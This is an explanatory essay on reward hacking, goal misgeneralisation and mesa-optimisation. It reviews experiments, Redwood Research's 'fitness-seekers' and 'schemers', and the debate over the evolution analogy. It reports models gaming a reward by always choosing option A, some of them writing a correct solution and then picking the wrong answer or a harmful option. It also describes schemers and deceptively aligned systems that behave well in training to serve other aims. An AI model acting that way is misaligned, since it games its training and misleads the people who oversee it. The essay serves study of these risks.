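In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer at option A every time. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. Control models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. All the models then took a test of 135 new questions with shuffled options.

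The control version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. The version trained with the correct answer always at A got about 26% right, roughly the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward.

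Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics, but they wrote out a correct solution and then chose A anyway. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, another language model classified 66% of responses this way, compared with 6% for the control. A simpler check, based on whether the reasoning ended with the correct number, put the rate at 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both methods showed a large increase.

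The preference for A spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the smaller Qwen model chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% for its controls. On a single question with one harmful option and one honest one, the same model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The original model and the control almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

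Any model that answers shuffled questions correctly chooses A about a quarter of the time, so choosing A was not a new behaviour. Training added a disposition to choose it whatever the question. Mishra and colleagues report that this disposition emerged during training and was not simply a bias of the original models. They also note that other researchers have found position biases in language models that had no such training, so a small initial preference for A might have grown. Researchers could test this by measuring each model's preference for A before training and checking whether the models with the strongest preference were the fastest to start choosing A whatever the question.

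The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage the models gave only a letter, without written reasoning, which made it harder to calculate the answer but no harder to choose A. Repeating the experiment with written reasoning from the start would show how much this mattered.

Another 200 steps of training on shuffled questions undid the damage in some models. But in two of its three runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the questions on other subjects.

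### Which motivations training favours

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the behavioral selection model, a general account of how training selects among goals. In this model, a motivation gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Its "fitness" is the influence it ends up having on the system's behaviour after deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the model to future AI systems that might pursue reward for its own sake.

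As a simplified illustration, suppose three motivations compete within a system, and each round of training multiplies a motivation's influence by the reward it earns. Two of them always earn 1, and the third earns 0.9. After 50 rounds, the third has about 0.5% of its original influence relative to the others. The first two are in the same proportion as at the start, because they earned the same reward every round. "Reach the coin" and "go right" also earn the same reward as long as the coin stays at the end of the level, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

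Redwood Research describes three families of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something else closely tied to being selected, such as being deployed.
- Schemers pursue some further aim and behave well in training because being deployed will help them achieve it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

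Behaviour in training can't distinguish these families, so the outcome depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies everywhere may be reinforced in more situations than a narrow one. Schemers also need an extra piece of reasoning, that they should behave well only while it serves their further aim. If training never uses that reasoning, it may gradually disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research presents these as reasons to find a motivation plausible, and says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise at all.

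Closely related motivations can be impossible to tell apart by behaviour. A system might seek a high reward for the whole task, or it might choose each action to maximise the total reward that follows it. These motivations lead to the same behaviour if the only reward comes at the end of the task, but they can differ if rewards arrive along the way. Training then favours the second, because it reinforces each action according to the rewards that come after it.

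Like natural selection, Redwood Research's model explains how something spreads better than it explains where it came from. The motivations that training can reinforce in a language model may include ways of behaving learned in pretraining, as they probably do in emergent misalignment. Whether a motivation is new therefore depends largely on what Redwood's model leaves to the priors.

### Telling a goal from a habit

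A system that always chooses the letter A may not have a goal, since the choice takes one step and a fixed habit would be enough to produce it. Researchers look for a goal by making candidate goals conflict, blocking the usual route to the outcome, or calculating how well a goal explains the behaviour.

The coin in CoinRun had always been beside a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent passed through and kept moving right.

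The agents also had a "critic", a component that estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and were not noticeably different whether or not a coin was there. So the critic and the component that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin, and the agent may not have had a single goal.

Such a test can only distinguish between goals the tester has thought of. If the agent passes through the wall, its goal isn't "go to the wall", but it could be to get as far as possible from its starting point. Similarly, A was always the first option in the multiple-choice experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the goal was to choose the letter A or the first option. Listing the options in reverse order would distinguish the two.

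*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests in which researchers gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It also performed about equally well on reflected or rotated versions of the mazes, where a model relying on a habit like "go right" would have done worse.

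With the door removed but the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. This could be a weak goal of collecting keys, a habit from text in which keys matter, or a guess that the key was there for a reason, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. The instructions had also explained what keys and doors do, so the model didn't have to discover the new route for itself.

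Blocking a route can also hide a goal. If a system has the goal but can't find another way to reach it, the tester would wrongly conclude that it lacks the goal, when it only lacks the capability. For this reason, Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little further tuning.

Langosco and colleagues measured goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was trying to reach some square, or it was following fixed rules without any goal. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent was goal-directed when it kept returning to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a single path and got lost when it started elsewhere. The method requires listing every goal the agent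 might have and judging beforehand how likely each one is. That is easy if the goals are squares on a grid, but the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Measuring goal-directedness from a network's internal activity still relies on such assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse feedback from those of models trained with dense feedback. Xu and Rivera treated sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness, so the classifier can detect goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption is correct.

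All of these tests show what a system pursues now. To show that a goal is new, researchers also need a baseline, such as the original model that Mishra and colleagues tested with the harmful question.

More capable systems may also recognise a test. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to stop using it afterwards. But it may not believe the offer, and if developers train systems not to misbehave in these tests, the systems may learn to distrust such offers.

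## Can training build an optimiser with an objective of its own?

The CoinRun agents kept running right when the coin was elsewhere, but a simple habit could explain that. Nobody showed that the agents compared plans, as a mesa-optimiser would. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced that term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that training might produce internal search, and that the search might serve a different objective from the one the developers trained for. A system could search without having a different objective, so each claim needs its own evidence.

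### Two optimisers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through options. The person who compared cap designs and chose that one was the optimiser. Similarly, a network can classify images accurately without optimising anything when it runs.

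The training algorithm, usually gradient descent, is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward it optimises is the base objective. If training produces a network that itself performs a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is Greek for "below" and is used as the opposite of "meta". "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

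An observer can describe any system as if it pursued some objective. Even a bottle cap could be described as having the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish that a system is a mesa-optimiser, so researchers have to look inside it.

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red, it might learn to search for routes to red things. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation in which the agent has learned to search for ways to achieve a different objective.

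### Why training might favour search

Training can give a network ready-made responses or a procedure for working out responses as needed. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions for that. The best chess programs in 2019 searched for moves as they played, though people had written the search algorithm.

Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible policies. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy. The network can contribute x bits of its own search in each situation, but building that ability uses up f(x) bits of training. Each situation then receives

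(P − f(x)) / N + x

because training has to divide its remaining effort among all the situations, while the network can direct its search at the one it faces.

For example, if P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 100 bits of training to build, the network can have at most 10 bits of search.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with 10 bits of search |
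|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

The two approaches break even at 100 situations. The calculation assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, which is rarely true. A chess player who learns to protect the king can use that lesson in millions of positions. Hubinger and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

They also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes can take much less space than a list of every turn through a long maze. If training favours simple solutions strongly enough, it might produce the general method even when it uses only one maze.

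Learning to predict people could have a similar effect. People make plans, so a system that predicts them well may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own decisions. This is relevant to language models, which learn from human writing. But a model that can predict what a planner will write doesn't necessarily share the planner's aims.

A network is more likely to develop internal search if it has memory that lasts from one step to the next, because it can then store partial results. Limiting its computing time makes internal search less likely. So does attaching a search program written by people, because search inside the network is then less useful.

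### Can a network afford to search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) challenges the argument from compactness. Human programmers prefer short programs because their time is limited, and the shortest program for a problem often involves search. A neural network instead has fixed limits on computation. In the post's example, it might be limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for partial results. Computation used to generate and reject bad moves can't be used to recognise good ones. Training might therefore favour a large collection of heuristics even when a search would be shorter to describe.

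The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random. Its argument also applies only to search, so a network could still steer towards an outcome as a thermostat does, by measuring the difference from a target and reducing it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. In the post, search means evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, who defended the original argument, uses the word for any general problem-solving method. People usually break a problem into parts or recall a similar one rather than list every option. Wentworth would count this as search, while the post calls it "not very search-like". A network could also combine the two approaches, using heuristics to choose a few candidates and comparing only those.

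The budget is also less fixed than it was in 2022. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers and use that text to store partial results.

Even if a network has enough compute to run a search, training may have difficulty finding one. The network has to be able to both generate candidates and evaluate them before it gains anything from either ability. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of the algorithm may have to be present before performance improves at all. In the Avida experiment, one population got past a similar obstacle only because an organism with a very harmful mutation happened to leave a descendant.

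Gradient descent has an advantage here because it adjusts every part of the network at each step. Let a be the strength of the part that generates candidates and b the strength of the part that evaluates them, and suppose the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent then changes a in proportion to (1 − ab)b and b in proportion to (1 − ab)a. If both start at 0.1, each makes the other grow faster as it increases, but if both start at exactly zero, neither changes.

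Random starting weights are rarely exactly zero, so two weak parts can develop together without two lucky mutations happening at once. They may still grow too slowly, or training may use their weights for something else first. The parts of the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues studied did develop together.

### Why the objective might differ

Training scores a mesa-optimiser on its outputs, so a wrong mesa-objective can persist, as "go right" did in CoinRun. This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to rule out that objective.

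Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds and is the only way to turn it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A system whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training can't use this to select one system over the other, because they behave identically.

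A substitute objective may also be easier to pursue. Children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. If they cared only about spreading their genes, they would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce their chance of having children twenty years later. Training can likewise build useful substitutes into a network, so the network doesn't have to recalculate how each action affects the reward.

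These substitutes fail when circumstances change. A cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors cleans well until it discovers it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner may vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

A mistaken belief can also hide a bad objective. Suppose a robot wants as little matter as possible to exist, and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean well until it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt. Hubinger and colleagues also warn of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training to serve a different aim, as Redwood Research's "schemers" would.

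None of this shows that the optimiser's objective will usually differ from the training objective. Many wrong objectives are possible, but training doesn't select among them at random. A diverse enough set of training tasks could make most of them fail, as a few levels with displaced coins did in CoinRun.

### The example of human evolution

Human beings are the usual example of an optimiser with an objective of its own. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, including copies in relatives, which biologists measure as inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced brains that can plan, but people plan for food, friendship, status and many other things besides spreading their genes.

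*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes hypothetical people who care only about genetic fitness. They would have no interest in sex with contraception, and would eat because they had concluded that they needed food to reproduce. Real people enjoy sex and food for their own sake. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, asks readers whether they would want to be killed so that their atoms could serve genetic fitness, and expects that few would.

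Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy, and "to some extent" as proof that such a thing is possible, but they warn that the analogy will not stand up to close scrutiny. Later writers have examined it closely because some predictions of disaster rely heavily on it. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argue that an AI system's abilities may suddenly spread to new areas while its good behaviour does not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn".

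### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that evolution did not train humans for fitness the way developers train a network to classify images. Selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. The favoured traits keep changing. For example, dark peppered moths spread when pollution blackened English cities, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner.

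He illustrates this with a breeder who prefers light moths. The breeder starts with 120 copies of a gene for lightness and 80 of a gene for darkness, and lets only the moths that look light enough reproduce. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the lightness gene and 2,600 of the darkness gene, so their fitnesses are 5,400/120 = 45 and 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was aiming at light moths, and it would be odd to say that the aim was fitness. The calculation only measures how much the lightness gene benefited.

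On this view, humans mostly still want what selection made them want. Sotala argues that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, since parents also had to want to raise them. Some foraging societies limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority either had children or wanted them. It would be mildly reassuring if an AI system kept the aims its training favoured as well as humans have kept the aims selection favoured.

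One reader replied that moths in a cage differ from moths in nature because a breeder chooses a colour and arranges reproduction to suit it. In the wild, colour changes because it affects survival and reproduction, so survival and reproduction are closer than colour to what the process selects for. The reader also compared the changing environment to self-play in Go, where the objective is still to win but a tactic may earn rewards only until opponents learn to defend against it.

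The same reader agreed that human drives are old, but argued that this is the problem, because a drive can stay the same while its consequences change. An agent might behave well because good behaviour serves some other drive, then serve that drive by different means when circumstances allow. Abstract drives leave the most room for this because they don't specify actions. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but in the twentieth century they helped lead people to eradicate smallpox, which their ancestors could not have attempted.

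Sotala accepts that a drive may stop producing the results that selection favoured, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect a drastic departure. In his account, computer games and contraception are new behaviours that serve old goals, so new behaviour alone is poor evidence of a new mesa-objective.

### Does gradient descent work like evolution?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution had an unusual structure that AI training doesn't share. Evolution adjusts genes about once per generation. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. In most animals, almost all of this learning is lost at death, but human culture let some of it pass to the next generation. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture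 would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that developers would have to do something very strange to repeat it. They would have to create an inner learner whose loss didn't include human values, give it billions of times more computation than the outer training process, and let it run without supervision. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the network's behaviour directly.

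He also denies that people in the modern world resemble a trained network facing unfamiliar inputs. A person born today learns in today's environment, so comparing that person with an ancient forager is like comparing two networks with the same design but different training data, not like testing one trained network in two environments.

This is a strong objection to treating human history as a forecast, but a weaker one to the claim that a different objective is possible. Genes supply some of the rewards a brain learns from, such as the pleasure of sweet food, and those rewards stayed much the same while the surroundings changed. The button and lamp example doesn't depend on evolution.

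In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist argues that pretraining leaves much less room for strange drives than natural selection does, because it gives more detailed feedback. Natural selection only makes some genes more common, which provides very little information about how to behave, while a language model receives a correction for every token in its pretraining text. The optimist also mentions that breeders have produced loyal dogs.

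The pessimist replies that breeding can also go wrong. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that reduced their neighbours' laying. Developers also follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, where the feedback is sparser. The optimist answers that reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, and that careful designers can predict many of these failures. The results on reward hacking show that designers don't always predict them.

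### Humans as an evolutionary success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that the reproductive outcome matters more than what people think about. He estimates that humans have left more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly led species to abandon reproduction, he would expect archaeologists to have found the remains of other civilisations that died out this way, but they have found none.

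Critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with the largest total number of copies. A gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes the whole species slightly less fertile will spread through the population even as the species declines.

Cannell answers that humans count as successful by any reasonable measure. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), he debates this with a writer called TekhneMakre, who points out that few men are eager to donate sperm and that many couples who could raise children choose not to. TekhneMakre also argues that humans may have become numerous as a side effect of technology, which they want for many reasons, and that they might stop copying their DNA if they had a better way to get what they want. Cannell calls this circular because it uses a prediction as evidence.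 He adds that some men have gone to great lengths, and even committed crimes, to father more children.

The debate led TekhneMakre to redefine the problem, calling an optimiser "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing but it tries to achieve another. Humans fit this definition regardless of their population size. It makes little sense to say that humans are misaligned with evolution's wishes, because evolution has no plans for the long-run future.

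Cannell's argument also depends on measuring success across a population. He concedes that the comparison with AI no longer holds if a single system suddenly takes over, because one individual's failures would not average out.

Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce a planner that doesn't aim at what the process selects for. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, and the differences Pope describes could make it more or less likely in a network. Researchers can now look directly for search inside trained networks.

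### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network can also choose a move in a single pass, without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether the network itself looks ahead to future moves.

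Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers gave it difficult tactical puzzles and slightly altered versions with a different best move. They copied the activations on one square from the altered position into the original. Changing the activations on the square where the player's second move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. If the network were only recognising a pattern that suggested the first move, the squares of later moves should have had no special importance.

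They also found an attention head that carried information from the square of that later move back to the square of the first. Blocking this connection hurt the network much more than blocking the head's other connections. In positions where the network rated a single line as best, a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The classifier shows that the information is present, and the interventions show that the network uses it. In follow-up work, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line, though this varied greatly between positions.

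Looking along one likely line is weaker than the search in the definition, which generates several plans, scores each and chooses the best. Leela's network also learned from games in which an outside search program had helped choose the moves. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* notes that AlphaZero's network has the same kind of training and may therefore misgeneralise in similar ways to a search. But Leela's network developed some look-ahead even with a search program to rely on.

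### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play it. The network had no built-in planner and no model of the game, but it had memory and could perform several rounds of computation before each move.

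In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the activations of a box-pushing agent. They trained simple classifiers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions mapped the agent's planned route. The map became more accurate as the network did more rounds of computation before the agent moved.

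The researchers then edited the plan by adding activation patterns that represented a different route. This could steer the agent, even onto a longer route that it would normally avoid, so the plans influence what it does. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if the network used that time to plan.

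Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the procedure to the weights of a network of this type. Some groups of activations store the direction a box should move from each square. These directions form paths, which the weights extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which lets the network use an alternative.

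This planning is much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser than Leela's look-ahead is. The network builds possible paths, discards some and acts on those that remain. Unlike textbook search, it handles the boxes separately and never represents whole future positions of the board. The result also fits their predictions about when search would arise, since the puzzles vary widely and the network has memory and time to compute.

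### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Researchers have also used "mesa-optimisation" for something different. Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a transformer can do this by performing gradient descent in its activations.

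Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the number that goes with 3. A simple learner would look for a weight w such that y = wx. If w starts at zero and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, one step of gradient descent sets

w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)

where η is the step size. With η equal to 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, weights the earlier outputs by the results, and adds them up, scaling by 0.2: 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the layer's weights to do this. They then trained small transformers on problems of this kind and found that the trained networks behaved very much like the layer they had constructed. They later described transformers of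 this kind as mesa-optimisers.

Other researchers have questioned how far this extends. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on such problems improved from layer to layer more like Newton's method, a faster way of minimising an error, than like gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the experiments relied on unrealistic assumptions about weights and training data. They found that in-context learning and gradient descent responded differently to the order of the examples in a real language model. Matching outputs are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different procedures can give the same answer on simple problems.

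Even if the account is right, it doesn't imply that the model has a goal of its own. The internal procedure reduces the error on the examples in the prompt, and training rewarded accurate predictions in the same kind of prompt. The "objective" is a step in a calculation, like the error a calculator might repeatedly reduce to find a square root. It isn't a preference for one state of the world over another, and it lasts only as long as the prompt. If the examples followed a curve instead of a straight line, the procedure would predict badly, but it wouldn't be skilfully pursuing a different goal.

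### Search without a rival objective

The Sokoban experiments are good evidence that training can produce internal search. The agent forms plans that nobody programmed, and these plans guide its behaviour. There is also evidence of look-ahead in Leela, a much stronger player of a harder game. The planning is new compared with the random network at the start of training, even if researchers recognise its parts from older search algorithms.

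Neither study found an objective that conflicted with training. The Sokoban network's plans work backwards from the target squares, which were the source of its reward. That doesn't prove its objective is the one its designers intended, since they didn't set out to test for substitutes such as a particular colour or position. The CoinRun agents did pursue a substitute, but Langosco and colleagues didn't show that they searched for ways to reach it. A pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser would both search and pursue a substitute objective, and none of these experiments found both in the same system.

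Language models are harder to classify. A model that writes out several plans and compares them is searching in a broad sense, but the objective usually comes from the prompt. To show that the model also had a mesa-objective, researchers would need to find a criterion in it that stayed the same across prompts and influenced which plan it chose.

Hubinger and colleagues also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledged that this was uncertain. The Sokoban network gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because it plans for each box separately and keeps plans in several layers. It can search without having a single place where a researcher could read off its objective.
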